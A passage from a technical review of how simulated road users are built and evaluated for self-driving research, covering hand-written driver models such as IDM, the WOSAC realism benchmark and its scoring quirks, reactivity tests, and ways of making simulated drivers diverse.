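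With $b = 3.5$ m/s² and $\tau = 1.1$ s, a car 30 m behind a leader doing 10 m/s has a safe speed of 14.2 m/s, so a car doing 15 m/s only has to slow a little. At 10 m the safe speed is 9.7 m/s, and slowing to it from 15 m/s within SUMO's default one-second step means braking at 5.3 m/s². That is above the normal limit of 4.5 m/s² for a car but within the emergency limit. With a step of a tenth of a second, the same rule would make the car brake at the emergency limit, so the realism of the reaction depends partly on the step length, which has nothing to do with drivers.

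### Pedestrians

Pedestrians don't follow lanes, so simulating them requires a different kind of rule. A common choice for simulated crowds is Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), which treats each pedestrian as a disc with a position, a velocity and a preferred velocity, usually straight towards a goal.

For each pair of pedestrians, ORCA finds all the relative velocities that would make the discs touch within a chosen number of seconds. If the current relative velocity is among them, it calculates the smallest change $\mathbf u$ that would take the pair out of danger, and gives half of that change to each. Pedestrian A may then choose any velocity $\mathbf v$ that satisfies

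$$\left(\mathbf v - \left(\mathbf v_A + \tfrac12 \mathbf u\right)\right)\cdot \mathbf n \ge 0,$$

where $\mathbf v_A$ is A's current velocity and $\mathbf n$ points out of the dangerous region. Geometrically this rules out everything on one side of a straight line. Each neighbour adds another line, and A takes the permitted velocity closest to the preferred one.

Suppose two people, each 0.6 m across, walk almost straight at each other from 6 m apart, both at 1.5 m/s. They will meet in two seconds. To just clear each other, they need about 0.6 m of sideways separation by then, which takes a sideways relative speed of 0.3 m/s, or 0.15 m/s from each person.

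The calculation works because each pedestrian makes half of the change needed to avoid a collision. If one is looking at a phone and does nothing, the other can correct for this only when it recalculates at the next step. A developer can instead have pedestrians make the whole change when they meet a vehicle, but then a crowd may always part for an ego vehicle that edges into it, much as IDM cars always brake.

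### Manoeuvres that have no formula

When a delivery van stops in a narrow two-way street, most drivers behind it check for oncoming traffic, cross the centre line and go round. An IDM car treats the van as a stationary leader, so it stops about two metres short and stays there. MOBIL can't help, because there is no second lane in the same direction. *TrafficSim* (Suo, Regalado and colleagues, 2021) calls this manoeuvre nudging and lists it among the things that rule-based road users could not reproduce, along with U-turns and negotiation at an unprotected left turn. IDM can't produce nudging or U-turns because it only outputs an acceleration along a lane, and both manoeuvres require leaving the lane.

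Hand-written driver models also leave out negotiation. In *Microscopic Traffic Simulation by Cooperative Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacchiani, Molinari and Patander (2019) report that cars at busy roundabouts and junctions in SUMO and VISSIM, a commercial traffic simulator, obeyed right of way and would not try to persuade other drivers to let them squeeze in. If the driver with priority stopped out of courtesy, the other car could wait forever because it still had to give way, whereas a person would see the gesture and go.

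Inattention is also missing by default. IDM has no reaction time, so its drivers respond at once to everything in front of them. SUMO has an add-on that introduces errors in what a driver perceives, but according to SUMO's *Driver State* manual page, the default settings represent perfect awareness. A developer has to lower the awareness value to see any effect.

Simulating rule-breaking and dangerous driving takes similar work. SUMO lets users configure unsafe drivers, for instance by giving them a time headway shorter than their reaction interval, and its documentation describes ways to cause collisions deliberately. Erdmann and Wagner find it somewhat ironic that SUMO's crash-free default driver, which took years of effort to develop, is the first obstacle to studying crashes.

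Hand-written drivers can misbehave, but modellers have to decide in advance how, how badly and how often. They have little to base that decision on for perception errors because, as Erdmann and Wagner point out, researchers can observe how a driver reacted but not what the driver perceived or why that led to braking.

### Adding more rules

The missing rules can be written by hand, and a single one is usually easy. A 2008 overview by Kesting and colleagues handles an amber light by placing an imaginary stationary car at the stop line and calculating how hard IDM would brake for it. At 50 km/h and 50 m from the line, IDM would brake at 3.6 m/s², so a driver with a braking limit of 4 m/s² stops, while one with a limit of 2 m/s² drives on. The rule adds one parameter and produces believable behaviour.

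A rule for passing a parked van has to distinguish the van from the end of a queue, account for oncoming traffic, choose a path, and specify what to do if the van pulls away halfway through the manoeuvre. Oncoming cars also need a rule, since a car partly in their lane is not a leader in the ordinary car-following sense, and so do cyclists who might be coming up on the inside. These rules interact. Even counting only pairs, ten rules have 45 combinations and thirty have 435, and an engineer has to get each one right or hope that it never comes up.

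Krauß proved that cars following the simple rule behind SUMO's default model would not crash, but Erdmann and Wagner describe a series of later repairs. For example, a follower with better brakes than its leader could hit it while braking, even though the two cars' final stopping positions were safe. SUMO now treats the leader's brakes as equal to the follower's in such cases. Updating speeds takes only about a third of SUMO's computing time, and junctions and lane changes take the rest.

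Each new rule also needs parameter values, and the manoeuvres that most need a rule are often rare. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) used MOBIL for its simulated motorway with standard parameter values from the literature, because lane changes were too infrequent in highD, a large set of recorded motorway driving, to estimate them reliably. A rule for mounting the kerb to let an ambulance through would be even harder to calibrate, because that manoeuvre is rarer still.

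### Random drivers

An easier way to get variety is to keep the formulas and give each driver different parameter values. Kesting and colleagues proposed this in 2008, using a set of typical drivers with random variation of about 20% around each. The last column below shows what each driver would do in the earlier example, 30 m behind a slower car, if all of them wanted to drive at 20 m/s.

| Driver | Time gap $T$ | Standstill gap $s_0$ | Maximum acceleration $a$ | Comfortable braking $b$ | Braking in the example |
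|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 1.8 s | 4 m | 1.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² |
| Normal | 1.5 s | 2 m | 1.4 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Aggressive | 1.0 s | 1 m | 2.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |
| Lorry | 2.0 s | 4 m | 0.7 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |

These differences matter because an ego vehicle that has encountered only the normal driver could fail to anticipate how late the aggressive one brakes. Random numbers can also change a driver's decision, as with the amber light or the politeness factor. But all four drivers in the table stay in their lane and slow down, and no value of $T$ or $b$ would make them go round the other car on the wrong side of the road.

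In 2021, Suo and colleagues used recorded city traffic to compare the variety of driving produced by IDM, a hand-written model, and TrafficSim, a model learned from recordings. They gave the IDM cars random maximum accelerations and desired speeds, and ran each scene 15 times for 12 seconds with each model. By one measure, the IDM drivers were more varied. The two most different runs of a scene were on average 4.01 m apart with IDM, compared with 2.50 m with TrafficSim.

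That variety rarely included what people had really done. Even in the best of the 15 runs, the IDM cars were an average of 4.97 m from the real cars' positions after eight seconds, compared with 1.13 m for the learned model. IDM's average run was only slightly worse than its best, at 5.39 m. Its cars kept to the centre lines of their lanes, so the runs differed mostly in how far each car had travelled.

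The comparison puts IDM at a slight disadvantage, because Suo and colleagues, who built the learned model, drew IDM's parameters from broad ranges instead of fitting them to their recordings. Better values would presumably have narrowed the gap in distance, but IDM would still have kept every car in its lane. The IDM cars also broke traffic rules unrealistically rarely, at 0.25% compared with 1.26% for the human drivers.

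Bacchiani and colleagues mention two earlier projects by other researchers that used more elaborate randomisation. One assigned IDM cars random speed profiles, and the other gave drivers a small set of intentions to choose from. The second comes closer to what is missing, but somebody still has to write the list of intentions.

### Why the formulas survive

IDM needs so little compute that in 2000, Treiber and colleagues could simulate about 100,000 cars in real time on an ordinary workstation. It also needs no training data and works on any road with lanes, including roads where nobody has recorded traffic.

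The formulas are also easy to inspect. If a simulated car brakes oddly, an engineer can put five numbers into the equation and see why, which is impossible with a neural network. Ransiek and colleagues say this makes a simulation more credible and helps meet legal requirements. IDM is also deterministic, so two versions of the driving software that behave identically will meet identical traffic, and any difference in the results comes from the software.

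IDM simulates traffic flow realistically, which is what it was designed to do. Treiber and colleagues gave it traffic data measured at the two ends of German motorway sections up to 13 km long. By varying only the time gap $T$, they reproduced the kinds of jam that had formed in between. IDM also produces stop-and-go waves that move backwards through traffic at about 15 km/h, as real ones do. Rahmani and colleagues write that models of this kind capture traffic in the aggregate but struggle with the variability of individual drivers. That is acceptable for planning motorways, but not for testing whether a car can turn left in front of one particular impatient driver.

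In 2024, Ransiek and colleagues listed 27 driving simulators, of which ten offered rule-based traffic and eight learned road users. Researchers still rank driving policies by how they perform in IDM traffic, and some mix rule-based characters into self-play. Keeping hand-written models as a first test makes some sense, because a policy that keeps crashing among such patient simulated drivers probably has a fault of its own, and finding that out takes very little effort.

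## Realism and reactivity: two different properties

*Realism* is how closely the distribution of simulated behaviour matches that of recorded human behaviour. *Reactivity* is whether a simulated road user responds sensibly when the ego vehicle departs from the recording. Replayed cars drive exactly as people did, but they do not respond to anything. IDM cars respond to the ego vehicle but drive unlike people. A behaviour model can also have one property without the other, and WOSAC, the benchmark researchers most often use to rank behaviour models, measures only realism.

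### Realism as a match between distributions

Drivers in the same situation do different things. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page for the 2024 edition of WOSAC, a simulator is realistic when the futures it generates have the same distribution as real ones. Let $p(x \mid h)$ be the probability that real traffic continues with future $x$ after history $h$, and let $q(x \mid h)$ be the probability that the simulator does. The simulator is realistic if $q = p$.

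Realism differs from staying close to the recorded path. Suppose half of the drivers who reach a certain junction drive on and half stop, and that after eight seconds the two groups are 80 m apart. One behaviour model matches this split: it drives on half the time and stops otherwise. Another always crawls to the halfway point, which no driver does. The crawling model is always 40 m from the recorded car. The first model is right half the time and 80 m off otherwise, so its average error is also 40 m. If the tester squares the errors before averaging them, the crawling model scores better.

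Distance from the recorded path can be a misleading measure of realism even when a simulated driver starts out on that path. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated car in a dangerous situation that the real car never faced. Swerving back to the recorded path would reduce the distance, but a human driver would deal with the danger first.

Nobody can observe $p$ directly, because each real situation happens only once. Waymo's researchers therefore measure the probability that the simulator gives to the recorded future. At the junction above, a model that drives on half the time gives every recording a probability of 0.5. A model that drives on 90% of the time gives half of the recordings 0.9 and the other half 0.1, so its geometric mean is only $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$. Over many recordings, this mean is highest for the model whose proportions match the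 drivers'.

Realism is also different from avoiding crashes. A car that never moves will never drive into anything, as Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, and real traffic includes distracted drivers, near misses and occasional crashes. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used hand-written safety rules to steer CAT-K, a learned behaviour model built on SMART, away from bad moves. Its collision rate fell from 4.7% to 4.2%, but its WOSAC score also fell, from 0.7647 to 0.7611. The drop in score is too small to show that safety reduces realism, but the result does show that fewer crashes need not mean more realism. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest WOSAC score crashed more often than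 the self-play agents that scored below it.

Some researchers therefore report realism and competence separately. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) adapted a policy trained on recordings from Boston to drive in Singapore. The rate at which the policy reached its goal rose from 42% to over 90%, and its WOSAC score rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. Training produced several versions, some better at reaching goals and others more humanlike, and the developer has to choose between them.

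### How WOSAC scores a behaviour model

Entrants run the simulations themselves and upload the results. The procedure is as follows:

1. The entrant receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic, as 11 snapshots, along with a map. The test set has about 44,500 of these scenes.
2. The entrant's model simulates the next 8 seconds, in 80 steps, for every road user present at the start, up to 128 of them and including the ego vehicle. It has to take in the updated scene as it goes. No new road users appear.
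3. The model does this 32 times, making different random choices each time. A full scene therefore has 128 × 32 × 80 = 327,680 simulated positions.
4. Waymo computes nine features for each road user. Four describe its motion: speed, acceleration, and the rate of turning and how that changes. Three describe interaction: distance to the nearest other road user, whether it collided, and the time until it would hit the vehicle ahead at current speeds. Two relate to the map: distance to the road edge, and whether it left the road.
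5. For each road user and feature, Waymo builds a histogram of the simulated values and looks up how probable the recorded values were.
6. A weighted average of the results gives the score.

If $\hat P(k_t)$ is the histogram's probability for the bin containing the recorded value at step $t$, and there are $T$ recorded steps, the likelihood for one feature is

$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \hat P(k_t)\right),$$

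which is the geometric mean of the probabilities. The 2023 edition gave collisions and road departures twice the weight of the other features. In the 2024 edition, as Wu and colleagues set out, motion counts for 0.20 of the score, interaction for 0.45 and the map for 0.35. Collisions and road departures together make up half of the total, according to Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*.

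### One feature by hand

Take an oncoming car in a left-turn scene, two seconds into the simulation, and suppose that its speeds in the 32 runs fall into ten bins like this:

| Speed (m/s) | 0–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 | 6–8 | 8–10 | 10–12 | 12–14 | Each of the three bins from 14 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.003 | 0.064 | 0.124 | 0.245 | 0.306 | 0.155 | 0.094 | 0.003 |

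WOSAC adds 0.1 to the count in every bin before calculating the probabilities, so the bin from 8 to 10 m/s gets a probability of (10 + 0.1) / (32 + 10 × 0.1) = 0.306. Without this addition, a recorded speed of 1 m/s, which falls in an empty bin, would have a probability of zero, and a single such moment would reduce the car's whole speed score to zero.

Suppose the recorded car was doing 9 m/s at two of the scored moments and 5 m/s at a third, and the same histogram applies to all three. The likelihood is $(0.306 \times 0.306 \times 0.124)^{1/3} = 0.23$. A more confident model that put all 32 runs between 8 and 10 m/s would get 0.973 for each of the first two moments but 0.003 for the third, giving a likelihood of only 0.14. It scores lower, despite being almost exactly right at two of the three moments, because it gave almost no probability to the speed recorded at the third.

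Cornelisse explains that the real histogram pools the speeds from all 80 steps of all 32 runs, 2,560 for each road user, and that WOSAC looks up every recorded speed in that one histogram. Montali and colleagues ignored timing on purpose, so that a simulated driver would not have to brake at the same moment as the recorded one. As a result, two simulated cars that brake four seconds apart can get the same speed score.

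Because of pooling, a perfect copy of the recording also does not score 1. If the recorded car spends half its time at 9 m/s and half at 5 m/s, 32 exact copies of it put half of the speed values in each of two bins. Each recorded speed then has a probability of about 0.5, so the score for speed is also about 0.5.

WOSAC treats collisions and road departures as a single yes or no for each run. If the simulated car collided in 2 of the 32 runs, the likelihood is about 30/32, or 0.94, when the recorded car did not collide, and about 0.06 when it did.

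### What a score is worth

Some simple policies show how to read the scores. All of these come from the 2023 edition.

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Random positions | 0.155 |
| Every road user keeps its last speed and heading | 0.287 |
| The same, with random noise added | 0.324 |
| Nobody moves | 0.501 |
| Best 2023 entry (MVTE) | 0.645 |
| The recorded drivers, copied 32 times | 0.722 |

Most of these figures are from Montali and colleagues. The score for the policy that never moves comes from the paper on Gigaflow, the self-play system, and Wu and colleagues reproduce it.

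Frozen traffic gets more than two-thirds of the recorded drivers' score. Its likelihood for speed is only 0.04, but it gets 0.86 for staying on the road, because most recorded cars stayed on it too. Cars that keep their last speed and heading do worse, since they leave the road at bends and hit the back of queues. One 2023 entry scored 0.420, below the frozen traffic, though Wu and colleagues' figure for frozen traffic comes from the validation scenes and the entry's score comes from the test scenes. A score of 0.5 is therefore a low bar, and the useful part of the scale is the narrow range above it.

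The recorded drivers' 0.722 is a practical ceiling. They score 1 for collisions and road departures but only 0.561 for speed and 0.33 for acceleration, for the reason given above. MVTE, the best entry, came within 0.08 of the ceiling. It nearly matched the recorded drivers on turning but scored about 0.1 lower on each of speed (0.445), acceleration, collisions (0.893), road departures and distance to others.

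Ranking the entries by average distance from the recorded path would have given a different order. MVTE's cars were 3.86 m from the recorded ones on average, compared with 2.13 m for the runner-up, MTR+++.

### Scores from different editions

Qian, Xiu and Tian (2023), in *The 2nd Place Solution for 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, report a score of 0.4697 for MTR+++. Montali and colleagues list the same entry at 0.608. In December 2023, Waymo corrected how it calculated collisions and road departures and rescored the entries, which raised most scores.

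Waymo changed the metrics again in 2024. It smoothed the estimates of speed and acceleration, replaced the rectangular outlines used to detect collisions with rounded ones, and reset the histogram bins. The 2025 edition, described on the current *Sim Agents* page, adds a feature that measures red-light running and calculates time to collision for vehicles only. Waymo keeps a separate leaderboard for each edition. A score of 0.72 matched the recorded drivers' score in the 2023 edition, but Cornelisse places it in the middle or towards the bottom of the 2024 leaderboard.

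Scores can also vary with the choice of scenes. Cornelisse used scenes in which no recorded car crashed or left the road, and found a ceiling of 0.820 and a floor of 0.454 for a random policy.

### Errors in the recordings

Cornelisse mainly criticises the half of the score that comes from collisions and road departures. In 5,000 randomly chosen training scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% a road departure. The recordings show ordinary driving, so Cornelisse attributes the collisions almost entirely to labelling errors, such as an outline drawn slightly too large. A model gets a higher score for reproducing these errors.

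In one test, Cornelisse kept the recorded paths but set every collision and road departure to "no", to represent a driver who behaves exactly like the human and never makes a mistake. This driver's score of 0.72 would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. The ranking is only approximate, because the test used training scenes and the leaderboard does not.

The yes-or-no treatment of crashes causes another problem. Cornelisse started from perfect copies in the cleaned scenes and added one collision to each of the 32 runs, which lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding a collision at every time step of a single run hardly changed the score. A simulated driver who has one slight scrape in every run therefore scores much worse than one who drives perfectly in 31 runs and collides at every time step of the other.

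Cornelisse focuses mainly on evaluating driving policies, for which the ideal is a perfect driver. Simulated road users, however, are supposed to make human mistakes, so it is sometimes right to give a flawless one a lower score. But copying labelling errors doesn't make simulated traffic more human, and road departures are so common in the data that these errors could noticeably affect the score.

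### When the ego vehicle leaves the recording

Log replay, which copies the recording, gives the highest WOSAC score, but it stops working as soon as the ego vehicle does something the recorded driver did not.

Even a small departure from the recording can cause a collision. If the ego vehicle brakes just 1 m/s² harder than the recorded driver did, it is 8 m behind the recorded position after four seconds. A car that was following at 8 m will have hit it by then, because that car is still replaying the path it took behind a faster car. A human driver would have eased off the accelerator. Montali and colleagues write that replayed cars make real drivers look far more aggressive than they are, because nothing can make a replayed car give way. They say a realistic road user should fall somewhere between replayed cars and the over-accommodating IDM cars.

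A reactive behaviour model has to predict what other drivers would have done if the ego vehicle had behaved differently. But the models learn from passive recordings of what did happen, a mismatch that Rahmani and colleagues call the causality gap. The likelihood method cannot evaluate these predictions, because there is no recorded future to compare them with.

The recordings can also mislead a model about causes. Wang, Xiang and their co-authors describe a car that brakes for an obstacle beyond the range of the recording vehicle's sensors, so the data contain the braking but not the obstacle. A model trained on many such recordings can learn to stop for no reason, even when the road ahead is clear, which would confuse the driver behind.

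### ReactSim-Bench

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, June 2026) tests reactivity alone. The ego vehicle follows a fixed path that differs from the recorded one, and the behaviour model controls all other road users. The model receives the ego vehicle's current position but not its future motion.

The paths had to be drivable and cause a conflict that the other drivers could reasonably avoid. To find them, Zhang and colleagues ran a planning network on busy scenes from nuPlan, 16 times per scene, without route instructions so that its paths would vary. They discarded paths that stayed close to the recording, left the road or caused no conflict, and checked the rest by hand. This left 2,636 scenes. The ego vehicle takes roughly the recorded path at a different speed in 937 of them, shifts sideways (for example, by changing lane) in 900, and heads in a different direction in 799.

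With log replay, at least one road user collided with the ego vehicle in 83% of the scenes. In 98%, a collision was less than half a second away at some point. Zhang and colleagues then tested six learned models and counted the collisions with the ego vehicle in which the other vehicle was at fault. They also ran each model as WOSAC does, with the model driving the ego vehicle as well. The likelihood in the last column comes from these runs and covers only the motion features.

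| Behaviour model | Collisions per scene, ego vehicle on a new path | Collisions per scene, model drives the ego vehicle too | Motion likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.983 | – | – |
| CTG | 0.620 | 0.253 | 0.272 |
| VBD | 0.228 | 0.082 | 0.298 |
| MTR | 0.146 | 0.078 | 0.238 |
| CAT-K | 0.1426 | 0.0095 | 0.365 |
| SMART | 0.1419 | 0.0125 | 0.351 |
| TrajTok | 0.1407 | 0.0099 | 0.365 |

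All six models crashed less than log replay, and the best ones crashed about a seventh as often, so models trained only on recordings learn something about reacting. But greater realism did not reliably bring greater reactivity. CAT-K had a higher motion likelihood than SMART and a lower collision rate when it controlled every vehicle, but their collision rates were about the same when the ego vehicle took a new path. CAT-K's extra training therefore did not improve its reactions. The difference of 0.0007 collisions per scene, about two collisions in 2,636 scenes, is too small to show that the training made them worse.

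MTR had the lowest motion likelihood of the six and strayed furthest from the recorded paths, yet it caused less than a quarter as many collisions as CTG.

In one scene, the ego vehicle joins a main road from a ramp earlier than the recorded driver did, and the car behind has to make room. When TrajTok simulates the car behind, it slows down in time. CAT-K's car slows down too little and hits the ego vehicle. CTG's car roughly keeps to the recorded path and also hits the ego vehicle.

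ReactSim-Bench is good at detecting simulated cars that yield too little but poor at detecting ones that are too cautious. Its collision rules never assign fault to a stopped vehicle, so frozen traffic would have no at-fault collisions. The benchmark checks whether responses are safe, lawful and physically possible, but not whether a person would have responded that way. A model whose cars brake far too early for everything could therefore do very well. Zhang and colleagues did not test IDM, which would have shown how well such a model does.

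When no recording shows how road users would have reacted, researchers can also ask people to judge the simulated reactions. *ReactDrive* (2026) presents a model that generates driving video in which the other road users respond to the ego vehicle. When the ego vehicle followed its recorded path, the test measured how closely the other road users followed theirs. When it took an altered path, human judges compared the responses with those in other models' videos and preferred ReactDrive's. Judges can notice timid reactions as well as aggressive ones, but what looks plausible to them may differ from what drivers do.

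### One model driving every car

In WOSAC, the entrant simulates the ego vehicle along with everyone else, and Waymo scores all of them on how closely they resemble the recorded road users. So the ego vehicle rarely departs from what the other road users' model predicts. If the model has learned that drivers usually wait at a certain left turn, its ego vehicle will usually wait, and its oncoming cars can drive on without reacting to it. If new driving software controls the ego vehicle instead and turns early, the oncoming cars may not brake.

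In the last four rows of the ReactSim-Bench results, SMART had 11 times as many collisions with an ego vehicle it didn't control as with one it did, and CAT-K had 15 times as many. Part of the increase comes from the ego vehicle's new paths, which were chosen to cause conflicts. But MTR's collisions only doubled, so the test in which one model controlled every vehicle greatly overstated the gap between MTR and the other two models.

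To reduce the problem, Waymo requires entrants to use separate models for the ego vehicle and the rest of the traffic, and to give each model only information about what has already happened. In principle, the traffic model could then work with any driving software. But an entrant can train both models on the same recordings, so that both learn the same patterns of behavior. Waymo also has to check the rule by hand, and Montali and colleagues found that MTR+++ did not fully follow it, because it chose collision-free combinations of paths for the ego vehicle and all other road users together. Montali and colleagues accept that entrants' control of the ego vehicle is a limitation and suggest testing with driving software the entrants have never seen.

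How often a model updates its plan also affects reactivity and realism differently. With an outside ego vehicle, Zhang and colleagues found that models generally reacted better if they updated more than once a second, although not every model improved and the extra updates let small errors build up. In WOSAC, nothing unexpected happens, so only the errors matter. When Montali and colleagues made Wayformer, a forecasting network, update ten times a second instead of twice, its score dropped from 0.575 to 0.338. MTR+++ came second while updating only once every two seconds, in which time a car at 45 km/h covers 25 m without responding to anything new.

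### Whether "realistic" has an agreed meaning

Rahmani and colleagues argue that the field has no consensus on what realistic simulation means in practice. Montali and colleagues found a similar lack of agreement in 2023, when they compared 13 earlier methods of evaluating simulated traffic. Ten measured collisions, but only six compared the distributions of simulated and recorded driving. The SMARTS paper called for realistic road users but measured collisions and completed missions, which don't show whether the vehicles drove like humans.

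WOSAC gave researchers a common definition and test of realism, but it did not settle which features of driving should count, or by how much. Cornelisse thinks a human-like car should blend in with human drivers, and that crashes should be ruled out as failures rather than reproduced at a realistic rate. Zhang and colleagues care about safe responses to unexpected events. In the traffic research that led to IDM, a model was good if it produced realistic traffic jams. It is also unsettled which road users to score. WOSAC scores a selected group in each scene, and Wang, Xiang and their co-authors added a second set of measurements covering every moving road user.

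These differences partly reflect different uses. A company estimating how often its software will crash needs simulated drivers to make mistakes as often as people do. For training a policy to merge, it matters more that the car behind responds when the merging car cuts in, even if its acceleration is slightly off. If a paper calls its traffic realistic without naming the measure, the edition and what controlled the ego vehicle, readers can't tell which of these uses the traffic suits.

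## Diversity: different drivers, different outcomes, rare situations

Diversity is the range of driver types, outcomes and situations that simulated road users cover. Drivers differ in style, and the differences last, so someone who follows closely on one street will probably do so on the next. A single scene can also end in several ways, even with the same people. Some situations are rare, such as a driver entering a junction three seconds after the light turned red.

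A simulator can have one of these kinds of diversity without the others. IDM drivers with random parameters have lasting styles, but each always responds to the same situation in the same way. A model that picks every move at random from a list of likely ones produces many outcomes, but the same car may tailgate at one junction and dawdle at the next. Either could run for days without producing a rare situation such as a wrong-way driver. According to *PersonaDrive* (2026), the rule-based drivers in CARLA and SUMO do not even vary in style, because they all avoid collisions and obey the law in the same way.

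### A yellow light

Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h, 40 m from the stop line, when the light turns yellow for three seconds. Half of all drivers keep their speed and cross the line after 2.9 seconds, just in time. The other half brake at a steady 2.4 m/s² and stop at the line. (The example ignores reaction times.)

A model of the average driver brakes at 1.2 m/s², halfway between drivers who stop at the line and drivers who cross it before the light turns red. It reaches the line after 3.4 seconds at 35 km/h, 0.4 seconds after the light turns red. The model therefore runs a red light, which none of the real drivers did.

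The table compares this model with four others. The gap is the average distance between the car's positions in two runs, four seconds after the light changes. At that point a car that drove on is 19.3 m ahead of one that is braking. The last column is the probability that the model places the car within 2 m of its recorded position, as a geometric mean over many recordings. The noisy model spreads its cars evenly between 12 and 72 m down the road.

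| Behaviour model | Could a single run be real? | Gap between two runs | Probability of matching the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | No | 0 m | 0 |
| Always stops | Yes | 0 m | 0 |
| Random noise | Rarely | 20 m | 0.07 |
| Stops 90% of the time | Yes | 3.5 m | 0.3 |
| Stops half of the time | Yes | 9.6 m | 0.5 |

A single run of the model that always stops looks normal, but an ego vehicle in that traffic would never meet a driver who goes through. The noisy model looks the most diverse because its gap is twice that of real traffic, yet most of its cars do something pointless, such as stopping 20 m short of the line. Only the last model is both realistic and diverse, and it needs the right proportions of drivers stopping and driving on in each situation. At 20 m from the line, nearly all drivers go on because stopping would take hard braking, while at 80 m nearly all stop.

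If half the drivers at a light go through and half stop, there may be two kinds of driver, or one kind that could do either. The two cases differ greatly over ten such lights. If driving style determines the choice, half the drivers go through all ten and half go through none. If each driver in effect tosses a coin every time, about two-thirds of them go through four, five or six. An ego vehicle that follows the same car for several streets could learn its habits in the first case but not in the second. An eight-second WOSAC simulation will seldom contain more than one light, so it can hardly distinguish the two cases.

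### Measuring diversity

Several measures of diversity are based on how much runs differ. Suo and colleagues compared the two most different runs of each scene, excluding runs that broke traffic rules. They warned that a model can still score well with varied but unrealistic traffic. In the yellow-light example, their filter would remove a noisy car that crosses on red but keep one that stops for no reason.

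According to *Flow-ERD* (2026), WOSAC's realism score compares simulated runs with a single recorded future, so it rewards some spread around that future but misses other plausible outcomes. *Flow-ERD* therefore adds a measure called Cross-Pair Diversity, which compares pairs of simulated runs with each other instead of with the recording. It measures the distance between each road user's positions in the two runs, scaled separately for each type of road user. A second version adds a validity check for vehicles, which should make it harder to raise the score by adding noise.

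The criticism of WOSAC is weaker for common outcomes than for rare ones. Across many yellow lights, some recordings show a car stopping and others show one going through, so a model that never produces one of these outcomes scores badly in some scenes. But if an outcome happens 1% of the time, then in 72% of scenes a perfectly calibrated model will not produce it in any of 32 runs. In those scenes, its results will look the same as those of a model that never produces it. A developer who trains only for the score has little reason to keep such outcomes. In *Flow-ERD*'s tests, realism and diversity traded off as the researchers changed how strongly training favoured variety.

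### Giving each driver its own rewards

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) gets many driving styles from one network. Gigaflow, the self-play system, randomly samples reward weights for each simulated road user at the start of a run. The weight ranges from 0 to 3 for a collision, 0 to 1 for crossing a red light, and 0 to 0.1 for harsh acceleration. Gigaflow also samples each driver's preferred position, up to half a metre to either side of the lane centre.

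In *reward conditioning*, the network receives the driver's reward weights $C$ along with its observation, so the policy becomes $a = \pi(o, C)$. Without $C$, the same manoeuvre in the same scene would earn a high reward in one run and a low one in the next, with nothing in the input to explain the difference. The network would then learn a compromise, like the average driver at the yellow light. Each driver sees only its own weights, so it has to cope with neighbours whose priorities it does not know.

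A rough calculation shows how a reward weight affects driving in Gigaflow. Reaching a goal earns 1, and a reward loses 0.1% of its value for each 0.3-second step of delay, so waiting ten seconds at a red light reduces the value of the next goal by about 0.03. Counting only that delay, and with no traffic coming, a driver gains by running the light if its red-light weight is below about 0.03. The weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that is about 3% of drivers. Every driver is still penalised for a crash at speed, because the collision penalty includes an extra 0.1 for every metre per second, whatever the weight.

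Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested which weights matter most by running 200 random sets of them on nuPlan scenes and grouping the resulting paths. The preferred position in the lane explained the most variation, followed by how close a driver had to get to its goal. Neither the collision weight nor the red-light weight was among the top six. In ordinary scenes, then, the drivers differed more in which lane or turn they chose than in how much risk they took.

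Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tested the same technique on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Pairs of cars that both had collision weights below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, one of the cars had a weight that low, compared with just under a fifth of pairs expected by chance. The weight for leaving the road had less effect. Cars with very low weights hit the road edge more often, but all cars with weights above 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, avoided it equally well, so three-quarters of the range added no diversity in this behaviour.

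Drawing reward weights evenly does not produce an even spread of behaviour, let alone the human distribution. As *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* points out, reward conditioning moves the design work from the reward itself to the choice of which weights to draw. The method does not by itself make half of the drivers stop at the yellow light, so a developer would have to adjust the ranges the weights are drawn from until they did.

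*SHRED* (2026) instead criticises Gigaflow's variety because all of its road users share the same vehicle dynamics and way of choosing goals. A pedestrian in Gigaflow is in effect a very small car, with a wheelbase and a steering angle. *SHRED* gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own dynamics, rewards and goals.

Gigaflow's random weights produce some rare behaviour, since they make a few drivers willing to drive against traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues added more by making up to 5% of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles and having up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments. These drivers have no information about their defect, so their driving gives neighbours no warning.

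This kind of variety is useful in the traffic but unwelcome in the ego vehicle. Rowe and colleagues also randomise the weights during training, but afterwards they fix them at a single "careful-driver" setting.

### Inferring a style from a recording

*Behaviour latents* are based on recorded drivers, unlike reward conditioning, which starts with invented ones. A latent is a short list of numbers that a model has to infer because it cannot be observed directly. Rahmani and colleagues describe an earlier example, TrafficBots, which gives each simulated driver a destination and a latent personality, both taken from recordings.

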